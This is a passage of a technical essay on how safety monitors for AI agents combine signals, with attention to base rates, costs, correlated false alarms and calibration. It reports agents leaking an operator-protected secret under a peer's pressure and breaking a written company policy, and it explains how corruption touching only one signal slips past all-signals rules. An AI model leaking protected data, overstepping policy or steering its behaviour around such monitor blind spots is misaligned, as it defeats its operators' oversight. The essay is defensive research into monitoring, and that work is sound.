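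The weak test alone makes 2,000 errors and the strong test alone makes 200. Requiring a person to pass both tests cuts false accepts to 1 but raises false rejects to 1,099. If passing either test is enough, there are 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject. Each combination makes 1,100 errors in total, 5.5 times as many as the strong test alone. Daugman concludes that a strong test is better alone than combined with a weaker one when both tests' thresholds are set at their cross-over points, where a test's false accept and false reject rates are equal.

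That condition on the thresholds is essential because the strong test alone makes only 100 false accepts, so requiring the weak test to agree can remove at most 100 errors. At its cross-over point, the weak test adds 999 false rejects. AND is worthwhile only if the operator loosens the weak test until it rejects very few genuine users. Daugman makes this point and gives the example of his iris system, which can accept a looser match if it requires both eyes to agree.

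He limits the weak test's false-reject rate under AND to twice the strong test's cross-over rate, or 0.2% of genuine users. This limit is too high if the aim is to reduce total errors. With the weak test at 0.15%, AND would already make about 250 false rejects, more than the 200 errors of both kinds that the strong test makes alone. The correct limit is roughly the cross-over rate itself, 0.1%.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best pair of thresholds for AND produces about 90 errors in total. At those thresholds, the weak test matches about 14% of impostors but rejects only 0.016% of genuine users. A weighted sum of the two scores produces about 11 errors. These figures depend on the extreme tails of the curves, so real tests would probably gain less. But the weak test does provide useful information, and Daugman gets 1,100 errors because he combines two verdicts at thresholds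 that suit each test on its own.

mheyman's *Read two biometrics, get worse results* (2005), a reply on a cryptography mailing list, argues that the result holds only if the system decides cases on which the tests disagree. If it left those cases undecided, Daugman's tests would make about 2 errors in 200,000 cases and leave about 2,200 for someone to examine. A safety monitor could do the same if its staff had time to examine the undecided cases.

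### Choosing the number of signals from costs

A false-alarm budget limits the staff's work but isn't based on how harmful a miss is. An operator who can estimate the harm from a miss and from a false alarm can calculate how many signals to require.

Let P be the probability that an agent is corrupted, given its signals. Quarantining it wastes the cost of a false quarantine with probability 1 − P. Leaving it running incurs the cost of a miss with probability P. Quarantine is therefore cheaper on average when the odds of corruption, P/(1 − P), exceed the cost of a false quarantine divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone read the signals. So the monitor should act when:

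likelihood ratio > (cost of a false quarantine / cost of a miss) × (odds of health)

In the support-agent example, 1 agent in 1,000 is corrupted, so the odds that an agent is healthy are 999 to 1. The next table applies the rule to three signals, each with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratios include the evidence from silent signals, so the ratio for exactly two firing signals is 34 rather than 324.

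| Signals firing | Likelihood ratio | Probability of corruption | Quarantine if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5,832 | 85% | 0.17 false quarantines |
| Two | 34 | 3.3% | 29 false quarantines |
| One | 0.20 | 0.02% | 5,010 false quarantines |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false quarantine, the monitor should require all three signals. If it is 100 times as bad, two are enough, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, one is enough. Among agents with exactly two firing signals, 29 are healthy for each one that is corrupted (last column), so quarantining them is justified only if a miss is at least 29 times as bad as a false quarantine.

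Adding up the costs over 100,000 checks gives the same answers. Here the cost of one false quarantine is 1.

| Rule | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 14,249 | 14,258 | 15,248 |
| Two of three | 752 | 1,004 | 28,724 |
| All three | 283 | 2,722 | 271,012 |

The operator needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false quarantine, because requiring two of three signals is the best of these rules whenever a miss is between 29 and 5,010 times as bad. The base rate matters just as much as this ratio. If 2% of agents were corrupted, requiring two signals would become the best rule once a miss was 1.4 times as bad as a false quarantine, and requiring one would become the best at about 250 times.

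Formulas from other fields often have a different base rate and a different balance between false alarms and misses built in. Yajnanarayana, Dwivedi and Händel (2015), in *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types*, combine the outputs of three radio-pulse detectors into a weighted score and report a pulse when the score exceeds zero. That threshold is correct when both errors are equally bad and a pulse is as likely to be present as absent. For a monitor with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold would be 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, if both errors were equally bad. With a threshold of zero, the monitor would quarantine on any two signals.

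An operator who doesn't know the base rate could set the threshold for the worst case. Gül and Zoubir analyze this minimax approach. If false alarms and misses are equally harmful, it sets the threshold so that their rates are equal, which makes the expected harm the same for every base rate. For the message classifier in the earlier example, both rates would be about 7%, and the monitor would quarantine about 7,200 healthy cases in 100,000 checks. When corruption is clearly rare, a rough estimate of the base rate is more useful than preparing for the worst case.

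The best k also depends on the number of signals. In *On counting rules in distributed detection*, Viswanathan and Aalo (1989) studied the effect of adding identical sensors while keeping either k or the number of sensors that need not fire fixed. In general, the probability of error does not approach zero in either case. An operator who adds signals should therefore recalculate k rather than keep a rule such as "any two" or "all but one".

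### Setting thresholds on healthy cases

All these calculations need false-alarm rates, which operators have to measure on cases they know to be healthy. Strict rules are hard to check this way. If a rule's true false-alarm rate is r, the probability that it raises no alarms in n independent healthy cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when r is at least about 3/n. So testers who see no false alarms in 1,000 cases can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

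The all-signals rule for the support agent has a calculated false-alarm rate of 0.0125%. To confirm directly that the rate is no higher, testers would need about 24,000 healthy cases without a false alarm. If the rate were exactly 0.0125%, they would expect three false alarms in that many cases, so the check would usually fail and they would need a larger sample.

Measuring each signal separately takes far fewer cases. A thousand healthy cases are enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, and the operator can then multiply the three rates. But multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among healthy agents, and the two language-model screens described earlier were not. An operator with only a thousand cases should count how often pairs of signals fire together, and should not claim a rate of 0.0125% for the whole rule.

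*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) builds such limits into a procedure for turning a monitor's scores into alarms. The tester first decides what unit an alarm applies to, such as a whole task rather than one step. For each healthy unit, the tester keeps only the highest score, so that repeated chances to raise an alarm don't inflate the false-alarm rate. The tester then sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores that keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget with 95% confidence. With 100 healthy units and a 5% budget, this is the second-highest score. If even the highest score doesn't meet the requirement, the monitor has no valid threshold and should not raise alarms.

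The smallest number of healthy units that permits a threshold is:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − budget)

This gives 59 healthy cases for a false-alarm budget of 5% and 29 for 10%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. In the two-signal example, AND is more practical than OR because a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate needs only 29 healthy cases, while OR's 0.5% rate needs about 600. The operator would still have to check how often both signals fire together.

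Gao applied the procedure to monitors that combine a language model's internal activity with the text it has processed. The four sets of tests involved recognizing high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model would refuse, whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task.

| Task | Healthy units for calibration | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget | Actual false-alarm rate, 10% budget |
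|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Browser task failures | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

An operator who selects signals by AUROC may choose the wrong ones, because a high AUROC did not guarantee good detection within the false-alarm budget. In the planted-instruction test, a different monitor that read only internal activity had an AUROC of 0.92 when scored on single attempts. With a 5% budget per case, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. For refusals, retraining a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%,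 so the technique is not yet dependable.

Combining internal activity with text gave mixed results. For high-stakes requests at the 5% budget, text alone detected 38%, internal activity alone 50%, and the weighted combination 64%. For refusals, the combination did no better than internal activity alone. For planted instructions, each source alone caught two of the 38 cases and the combination caught one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the correct likelihood ratio does best, but weights learned from limited data may be wrong.

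The planted-instruction thresholds also exceeded their false-alarm limit. Gao had 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would be at most 10%, but the monitors flagged 19% to 20% of the 75 healthy test cases. One monitor flagged 14 of them. If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, the probability of it flagging 14 or more was about 0.2%. The test used different user tasks, and their healthy cases evidently produced higher scores. More calibration cases of the old kind would not have solved this. An operator has to calibrate on the work the agents do and check the false-alarm rate again when that work changes.

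Some operators set the budget as a maximum number of alerts instead of a rate. This caps the workload even if the false-alarm rate rises, but the alerts staff see can then depend on the order in which they arrive. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded system logs through five intrusion detectors with a vote and a cap on alerts. In one replay, earlier alerts filled the queue, so a cap of ten discarded both alerts about an attack, although four of the five detectors had agreed on them. Raising the cap recovered them. An operator who needs a cap could let a new alert replace a weaker one in the queue, ranked by the weighted score.

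## When signals share their errors

Real signals often fire on the same healthy agents. When they do, a monitor that requires several signals to agree quarantines many more healthy agents than the product of the signals' false-alarm rates predicts.

### Dependence among healthy and corrupted agents

A correlation measures how strongly two yes-or-no signals tend to fire together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fire on the same cases. If the signals fire with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their correlation is ρ, then:

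both fire: p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The two square roots are the signals' standard deviations. Suppose each signal has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their correlation among healthy agents is 0.3. If the signals were independent, both would fire on 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of healthy agents. The correlation adds 0.3 times the product of the standard deviations. That product is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%, so the correlation adds 1.43%. Both signals therefore fire on 1.7% of healthy agents, almost seven times as many as if they were independent.

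A rule that requires both signals catches more corrupted agents when the signals tend to detect the same ones. If each signal detects 90% of corrupted agents, both fire on 81% of them when the signals are independent and on 84% when their correlation is 0.3. The table shows how the rule performs on the usual 100,000 checks, 100 of which are of corrupted agents.

| Correlation, healthy | Correlation, corrupted | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Precision |
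|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 81% | 250 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.25% | 84% | 250 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.7% | 81% | 1,673 | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 84% | 1,673 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 90% | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The same correlation increases false alarms among healthy agents by a much larger factor than it increases detection of corrupted ones. Detection can rise only from 81% to 90%, the rate of a single signal, while false alarms can increase twentyfold. Correlation improves detection more when the signals are weaker. If each signal detected only 40% of corrupted agents, a correlation of 0.3 would raise joint detection from 16% to 23%.

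Shared errors have the opposite effects on a rule that acts on either signal. Shared false alarms lower its false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 8.3%, and shared misses lower its detection rate from 99% to 96%.

Shared false alarms also weaken the evidence from a second signal. If the signals have a correlation of 0.3 among healthy agents, the second signal to fire multiplies the odds of corruption by only 2.7, instead of the 18 it would if the signals were independent.

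Even a small correlation matters when false alarms are rare. The two language-model screens described earlier had a correlation of only about 0.19 on harmless requests, yet both flagged the same request twenty times as often as independence predicts. The range of possible correlations also depends on how often each signal fires. If one signal fires on 1% of healthy agents and the other on 5%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.44. At that value, the second signal fires on every healthy agent that sets off the first, so requiring both removes none of the first signal's false alarms.

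Testers have to calculate these correlations separately for healthy and corrupted cases. If half the cases in a test are corrupted, two conditionally independent signals, each with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, have a correlation of 0.72 across the whole test, entirely because both correctly detect corruption.

### Why separately built signals fail on the same cases

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether these versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests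 before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on about 126 inputs. In fact, two or more failed on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program, but their result shows that having separate teams write the versions does not guarantee independent errors.

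Sometimes the students had made the same mistake. In other cases, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), versions failed on the same input because of different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and hard inputs are hard for everyone. They defined an input's difficulty as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. For two versions written independently:

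both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the rate of joint failure we would expect if the versions failed independently. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so even versions written by teams that never communicate will fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same formula applies to false alarms, where difficulty is now the probability that a signal fires on a particular healthy agent. Suppose 5% of healthy support agents are dealing with a product recall. Each signal fires on 57% of these agents and on 2.3% of the rest, so its overall false-alarm rate is 5%. The signals are independent within each group, but both fire on 1.7% of healthy agents, the same rate as for two signals with a correlation of 0.3. Of these joint false alarms, 97% involve agents dealing with the recall.

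An operator who knows about the recall can remove most of these false alarms by raising the thresholds for the affected agents. If each signal fired on only 5% of those agents, the joint false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.06%. The monitor would detect less corruption among them, but it would no longer count one harmless event as two pieces of evidence.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to versions that teams write by different methods. An input can then be hard for one method and easy for the other. The covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This can reduce false alarms only slightly. Two independent signals with false-alarm rates of 5% would both fire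 on 0.25% of healthy agents, so a negative covariance can lower the joint rate by at most 0.25 percentage points.

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A flood, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance error can disable two pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units, and the rest occur independently. For n signals that each have a false-alarm rate f, this gives approximately:

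all fire: β × f + ((1 − β) × f)ⁿ

Adding signals shrinks only the second term. With three signals, a 5% false-alarm rate and a β of 10%, the first term is 0.5% and the second is 0.009%. The all-signals rule's false-alarm rate is about forty times the 0.0125% it would be if the signals were independent, and its precision drops from 85% to about 13%. Adding more signals with the same common cause cannot bring the false-alarm rate below 0.5%.

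Under the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, engineers estimate β from a checklist that includes physical separation and the use of different technologies. The resulting values for sensors range from 1% to 10%, but they describe hardware failures and may not apply to software monitors. The two language-model screens shared about a fifth of their false alarms, which corresponds to a β of about 20%.

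### Overlap between language-model monitors

Monitors built from language models can share errors because they learned from the same labels. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Xiaowei Huang compared four verdicts on 456 runs in which an agent helped mobile-phone customers. An outcome check tested whether each run reached the required result. A rule check looked for violations of the company's written policy, and a support check looked for actions that the agent's own observations did not justify. The fourth verdict came from a monitor Huang trained to predict the outcome check's verdict. The correlations in the table are calculated from Huang's counts.

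| Pair | Runs that both flag | Prediction if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained monitor and outcome check | 161 | 93 | 0.61 |
| Rule check and support check | 102 | 87 | 0.18 |
| Rule check and outcome check | 178 | 171 | 0.07 |
| Rule check and trained monitor | 131 | 136 | −0.05 |
| Support check and outcome check | 46 | 59 | −0.13 |
| Support check and trained monitor | 30 | 47 | −0.17 |

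The only strong correlation is between the trained monitor and the outcome check, which supplied its labels. The monitor also learned the outcome check's blind spots. In 30 runs, the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, which the policy forbids. The outcome check passed 22 of these runs, and the monitor flagged none of the 30. After Huang retrained the monitor on labels for this rule, it caught 22 of the 30, although 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

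The counts mix good and bad runs. They also include four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so they are less informative than 456 separate cases would be.

Signals can also overlap because of how they are defined. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested five detectors of faults in written reasoning. Each detects a different mismatch between the answer a model's internal activity favors and the reasoning the model writes. Over 12,004 answers, the scores of four detectors had an average correlation of 0.59, with a correlation of 0.94 for one pair. The fifth had an average correlation of −0.15 with the others.

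Two of the five detectors never fired alone. One of them looks for answers that a model settles on at least two steps before writing them. During those steps, the written reasoning lags behind the internal answer, which sets off another detector. All five detectors fired together on 8.7% of answers. If the two that never fired alone had been independent of each other, those two alone would have fired together on only 3.4%.

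An operator who counted these detectors as five separate signals would overestimate the evidence. The effective number of signals can be much smaller than the actual number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the four related detectors this gives 1.4, so averaging their scores reduces random variation only about as much as averaging 1.4 independent scores. Some of the correlation may come from several detectors correctly recognizing the same faults, which Li and colleagues do not separate from shared mistakes. Even so, a k-of-n rule would work better if it counted the four as one signal and the fifth detector as another.

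Anand and colleagues tested five language models on system logs, and their evidence covers only harmless activity. Of the false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, while 19 came from four or more. The researchers suggest that combining different models might therefore reduce false alarms.

The models still agreed more often than independent errors would predict. On one dataset, they had to decide whether each of 145 harmless sections of log showed an attack, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 8% to 80%. If their errors had been independent, about three sections would have drawn false alarms from four or more models, but 14 did. The explanations for 18 of the 19 widely shared false alarms relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which can mislead any model that reads them.

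Two of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 115 and 116 of the 145 harmless sections, so at least 86 sections must have been flagged by both. A rule requiring both models to flag a section would therefore still have flagged at least 59% of them. Most of this overlap would occur even if the models' errors were uncorrelated, because each model alone flagged about 80%.

Changing the log format had a larger effect on which errors occurred. Anand and colleagues gave the models some of the activity in two formats, as raw logs and as a condensed list of actions. Of 75 false alarms, only one appeared with both formats. A monitor could raise an alarm only when both formats produce one, but its designers would first have to check how many real attacks are flagged in both.

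Advani compared a trained detector with a language-model judge, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and rates it. Both looked for agents that falsely claim success. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41 across good and bad cases. Their ability to tell good cases from bad probably explains little of this correlation, because even the best judge had an AUROC of only 0.64. If the scores followed bell curves and half the cases were bad, that ability would produce a correlation of about 0.14.

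Correlated scores can produce alarms that are much less correlated. If bell-curve scores had a correlation of 0.41 among healthy cases, two signals with 5% false-alarm rates would fire together on about 1.0% of them. That is four times the rate expected from independent signals, but the correlation between the alarms would be only 0.15. The judge still added some information, since a score weighted 75% to the detector and 25% to the judge raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

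Using models from different companies does not reliably make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, which is a reason to mix developers. It also reports higher correlations between more accurate models, so choosing the best model from each company could undo some of the benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers and reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

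A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and handing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Possible reasons include similar training and overly literal reading of the instructions, but the data could not distinguish between them.

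One response is to give less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a filter that does this. It also proposes a filter for errors concentrated in a small group of judges, which ranks examples by their support from judges outside that group. No fixed rule it tested worked best in both situations, so an operator needs to know which signals share errors before choosing how to discount them.

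### Agents pressed to leak a secret

A second detector may add nothing if it reads the same input as the first. Leonidas Raghav tested this in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, using two agents called the target and the peer. The target works in a simulated office and can read a file containing a secret, such as an access token for a software system. Its operator has told it never to share the secret outside that file. The peer asks for the secret on a shared team channel for up to 20 rounds. In a typical leak, the target refuses several times, the peer describes the request as a routine handoff, and the target posts the secret.

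Each episode is one such conversation, and each call is one request to the target's model, ending in a reply or an action. The secrets are random strings, so Raghav could identify leaks exactly by searching the target's output. In control episodes, the peer discusses ordinary work and never asks for the secret, and the target never leaked it.

Three detectors tried to identify the call that would leak before the target wrote anything:

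- A probe, which is a small linear classifier, read the target model's internal activity at the end of its input.
- A decision model called Jev read the text of that input, with the secret masked, without any training on the task.
- A simple text classifier learned from the same labeled calls as the probe, using only which words and phrases appeared.

Raghav trained the probe and the text classifier on one set of episodes and tested them on another. The main test used Qwen3-32B, which leaked in 38 of 89 episodes and refused throughout the other 51. The AUROC for telling leaking calls from other calls in the same scenario and round was 0.98 for the probe, 0.96 for the text classifier and 0.75 for Jev. Most of the probe's advantage over Jev therefore came from training on labeled examples rather than from access to the model's internal activity.

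Raghav set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in the control episodes used for development. In the test, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of calls in refusing episodes. About a quarter of the calls it flagged were real leaks. At a slightly lower flag rate, Jev caught 10 of the 38.

This threshold would suit sending single calls to a reviewer, but it would be a poor one for quarantine because the probe flagged at least one call in 59% of refusing episodes. So Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, which allowed a flag in no more than about one refusing episode in twenty. It halted 2 of the 51 refusing episodes but caught only 10 of the 38 leaking ones by their first leak.

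Even that result is optimistic, since Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test episodes to show the trade-off. When he set it using the probe's training episodes, it flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of about 5%. A probe fits its training data more closely than new data, which probably made the healthy training episodes look too safe. An operator has to set such a threshold using healthy episodes that were not used in training.

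Raghav then had the monitor halt an episode only when the probe and a text detector both flagged the same call. The table compares the best pairings with the probe alone under two limits on how many refusing episodes the monitor may halt.

| Rule | Leaks caught, 5% limit | Leaks caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10 of 38 | 17 of 38 |
| Probe and text classifier | 9 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
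| Probe and Jev | 5 of 38 | 11 of 38 |

Neither pairing caught more leaks than the probe alone. Jev was a weak second signal here, catching only 4 of the 38 leaking episodes by itself at a similarly strict setting. The text classifier was nearly as accurate as the probe, so weakness does not explain its result. As the earlier bell-curve example showed, two equally good independent signals can detect considerably more than one at the same false-alarm rate. But the probe and the classifier may well have made many of the same errors, because they read the same conversation and much of the useful information seems to arrive in the latest message. Raghav does not report how often they flagged the same harmless calls, which would test this directly.

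The numbers are too small to rule out a benefit from pairing, and a difference of one episode is almost no evidence about which rule is better. At the 5% limit, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 58% for the probe alone and from 0% to 66% for the pairing with the text classifier. Choosing thresholds on the test episodes should have favored the pairings because they had more thresholds to adjust, so their failure to do better is weak evidence against them.

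The setting was also narrow. The six scenarios share one template, and a simple search for the exact secret would have caught every leak once the target had written it. The probe may be more useful for leaks that an agent rewords or encodes, but the experiment included none.

Further experiments suggest that permitted disclosures, which are harmless, could set off both detectors. Raghav ran new episodes in which the operator allowed the target to share the value. When the target had just read the protected file, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones that followed an immediate request. The probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming. Another detector trained to recognize disclosures would probably flag permitted ones too, but a check of the agent's permissions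 could distinguish them from forbidden ones.

### Testing whether a second signal helps

Counting joint alarms on known healthy cases reveals strong dependence more reliably than weak dependence. If two signals are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 healthy cases should produce 2.5 joint alarms on average. A correlation of 0.3 would raise that to about 17, which is easy to notice. A correlation of 0.05 would nearly double it, to about five, but a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the increase only about a third of the time.

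A tester who finds no significant correlation should not assume there is none. It is safer to calculate an upper limit on the joint false-alarm rate. If three joint alarms occur in 1,000 healthy cases, the rate could be as high as about 0.8% with 95% confidence. The operator should plan for this figure rather than the 0.25% found by multiplying the signals' separate rates. Repeated attempts at the same task should count as one cluster, because a single hard task can produce several joint alarms.

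The sample must also include harmless events likely to set off several signals. A thousand randomly chosen cases from a quiet week may contain no recall, system migration or holiday rush. Testers should deliberately collect cases from these events, report the joint false-alarm rate for each type of event, and weight each rate by how often that type occurs. If most joint alarms come from one type of event, separate thresholds for that type may solve the problem without a new signal.

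Low correlation with other signals does not by itself make a signal useful, since one that fires at random is independent of both the other signals and corruption. To be worth using, a combination must detect more corruption than the best single signal under the same limit on false alarms, on cases not used to set the thresholds. Raghav made this comparison, but he chose the thresholds on the test cases. A larger version would need enough corrupted cases to measure a difference of a few percentage points.

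The most promising second signals use evidence that is unavailable to the first. If the first signal is based on the support agent's messages, the second could be based on comparing a claimed refund with the payment records. Neither an attacker's rewording of a message nor a customer's unusual phrasing changes those records. Advani likewise recommends checking an agent's claims against the state of its environment for high-stakes uses. For leaks, Raghav suggests checking the drafted reply before the agent sends it, or using a reviewer with other information.

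A signal can also be useful because it tracks an innocent explanation for other warning signs. A record of current product recalls is one example. During a recall, odd refunds and unusual record searches are likely to have the same harmless cause, so a monitor that checks the record can require stronger evidence before it quarantines an agent. The record does not detect corruption itself, since it looks the same for healthy and compromised agents.

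## Corruption that shows in only one signal

Signals that use separate evidence share fewer false alarms, but the more they differ in what they measure, the more likely an attack or fault is to affect only one of them. An attacker who wants customer data could make the support agent open thousands of records while its tool calls and messages look ordinary. Only the record signal would fire, so a monitor that requires all three signals would leave the agent running.

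### What an all-signals rule discards

The earlier detection rates are for corruption that affects all three signals. Suppose instead that it affects only one or two. Each affected signal fires on 90% of corrupted agents, and each unaffected signal fires on 5%, the same rate as on healthy agents.

| Signals affected | Any of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
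| Two | 99% | 82% | 4% |
| One | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |

When corruption leaves one signal unaffected, the all-signals rule can detect it only if that signal raises a false alarm at the same time. Improving the affected signals barely helps. Even if corruption affected one signal and that signal caught every case, the rule would detect only 0.25% of cases. Reducing false alarms in the unaffected signals makes detection worse, because the rule depends on those false alarms. The two-of-three rule detects corruption fairly well when one signal is unaffected, but not when two are.

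The all-signals rule also ignores how far each score is from its threshold. In the earlier two-signal example, it left an agent running when one score was very high and the other was just below its threshold. It treats that agent the same as one that scores −1 on both signals, although a healthy agent is about 3,000 times as likely as a corrupted one to produce two scores of −1.

The rule also discards detail about the agents it quarantines. Scores of 1.3 and 1.3 produce the same alarm as scores of 5 and 5, so staff can't use the alarm to decide which agent to examine first.

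### Silent signals and missing signals

A signal may not fire because its reading was normal, because it produced no reading (for example, after a log collector crashed), or because it can't detect the kind of corruption present. An all-signals rule leaves the agent running in all three cases, but each gives different evidence about whether the agent is corrupted.

If a signal has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it stays silent on 10% of corrupted agents and 95% of healthy ones. A silent reading therefore divides the odds of corruption by 9.5. A missing reading leaves the odds unchanged, as long as readings go missing equally often for healthy and corrupted agents. (An attacker who can suppress a signal breaks this condition, which a later section covers.)

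Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is corrupted, and the record and tool-call signals both fire for a particular agent. If the message classifier runs but does not fire, the probability that the agent is corrupted is 3.3%, and quarantine is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 29 times as bad as a false quarantine, as calculated earlier. If the classifier's reading is missing, the probability is 24%, and a miss needs to be only about 3 times as bad.

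Silence also means less if the signal can't detect every kind of corruption. Let a be the share of corrupted agents whose corruption affects the signal, d its detection rate on those agents, and f its false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of a silent reading is then:

(a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × (1 − f)) / (1 − f)

If the message classifier can respond to only half of all corruption, the ratio is 0.55, so the absence of an alert cuts the odds of corruption by a little less than half. If the other two signals fire and the classifier does not, the probability of corruption would be 15%. An operator who measured the classifier only on attacks that involve suspicious messages would use the ratio for a = 1 and estimate the probability at 3.3%.

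When a reading is missing, the operator can apply the rule to the remaining signals, but the false-alarm rate will change. Requiring both of two signals gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, twenty times the rate for requiring all three. Until the missing signal returns, the operator can either accept more false alarms or use stricter thresholds.

Some systems count missing information as a warning sign. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that scores an AI agent's risk from its configuration and behavior. An agent with an unknown source of input gets a higher risk score than one that declares an external source. This makes sense if undeclared sources are more common among dangerous agents. However, Quadri based the weights on published guidance, internal attack tests and expert judgment, and says they have yet to be calibrated on operating data.

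### When corruption moves one of two scores

Suppose corruption in the two-signal example raises only the record score, by 2, and all three rules have the same false-alarm rate. Under the all-signals rule, the record signal fires on 76% of corrupted agents and the tool-call signal on 10%, so both fire on 7.6%. The sum of the scores now shifts by 2 divided by √2, or 1.41, and 18% of corrupted agents exceed the threshold of 2.33. The any-signal rule detects 29%, nearly all of them through the record signal.

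An operator who knew that corruption would affect only the record score could ignore the tool calls and detect 37%. Usually nobody knows this in advance. One way to prepare for both possibilities is a mixed rule that quarantines an agent if both scores exceed 1.47 or if either exceeds 2.81.

Among healthy agents, 0.50% exceed 1.47 on both signals and 0.49% exceed 2.81 on at least one. About 0.03% meet both conditions, so quarantining agents that meet either one gives a false-alarm rate of 0.96%. The table compares the rules, all of which stay within the 1% limit on false alarms.

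| Rule | Detection if both scores move | Detection if only the record score moves |
|---|---|---|
| All-signals | 58% | 7.6% |
| Sum of scores | 69% | 18% |
| Any-signal | 49% | 29% |
| Record signal alone | 37% | 37% |
| Mixed rule | 62% | 24% |

The mixed rule and the sum detect more than the all-signals rule in both cases. The any-signal rule detects less than the all-signals rule when both scores move, but more overall once about a third of corrupted agents show only one symptom.

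If the operator can estimate how often corruption affects one signal, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule. Let L₁ and L₂ be the likelihood ratios of the two scores when corruption affects them, and let q be the share of corrupted agents with only one affected signal, split equally between the two signals. The monitor should then act when this average exceeds a threshold:

(1 − q) × L₁ × L₂ + (q / 2) × (L₁ + L₂)

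For example, scores of 3 and 0 have a ratio of 7.4 if corruption always moves both signals. The sum rule doesn't quarantine an agent with these scores because its threshold is a ratio of about 13. If half of all corruption affects only one signal, the same scores have a ratio of 17, while scores of 1.3 and 1.3 have a ratio of only 2.6. Yet the all-signals rule quarantines the agent with scores of 1.3 and 1.3 and leaves the one with scores of 3 and 0 running.

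KYA uses a related idea when it scores an agent's configuration. Each risk factor adds to the score, and certain combinations then multiply the total. For example, the score is multiplied by 1.5 if an agent can run code and takes input from users. The combined multiplier stays between 1 and 2, so these combinations can raise the score further, but a factor that appears alone still counts in full.

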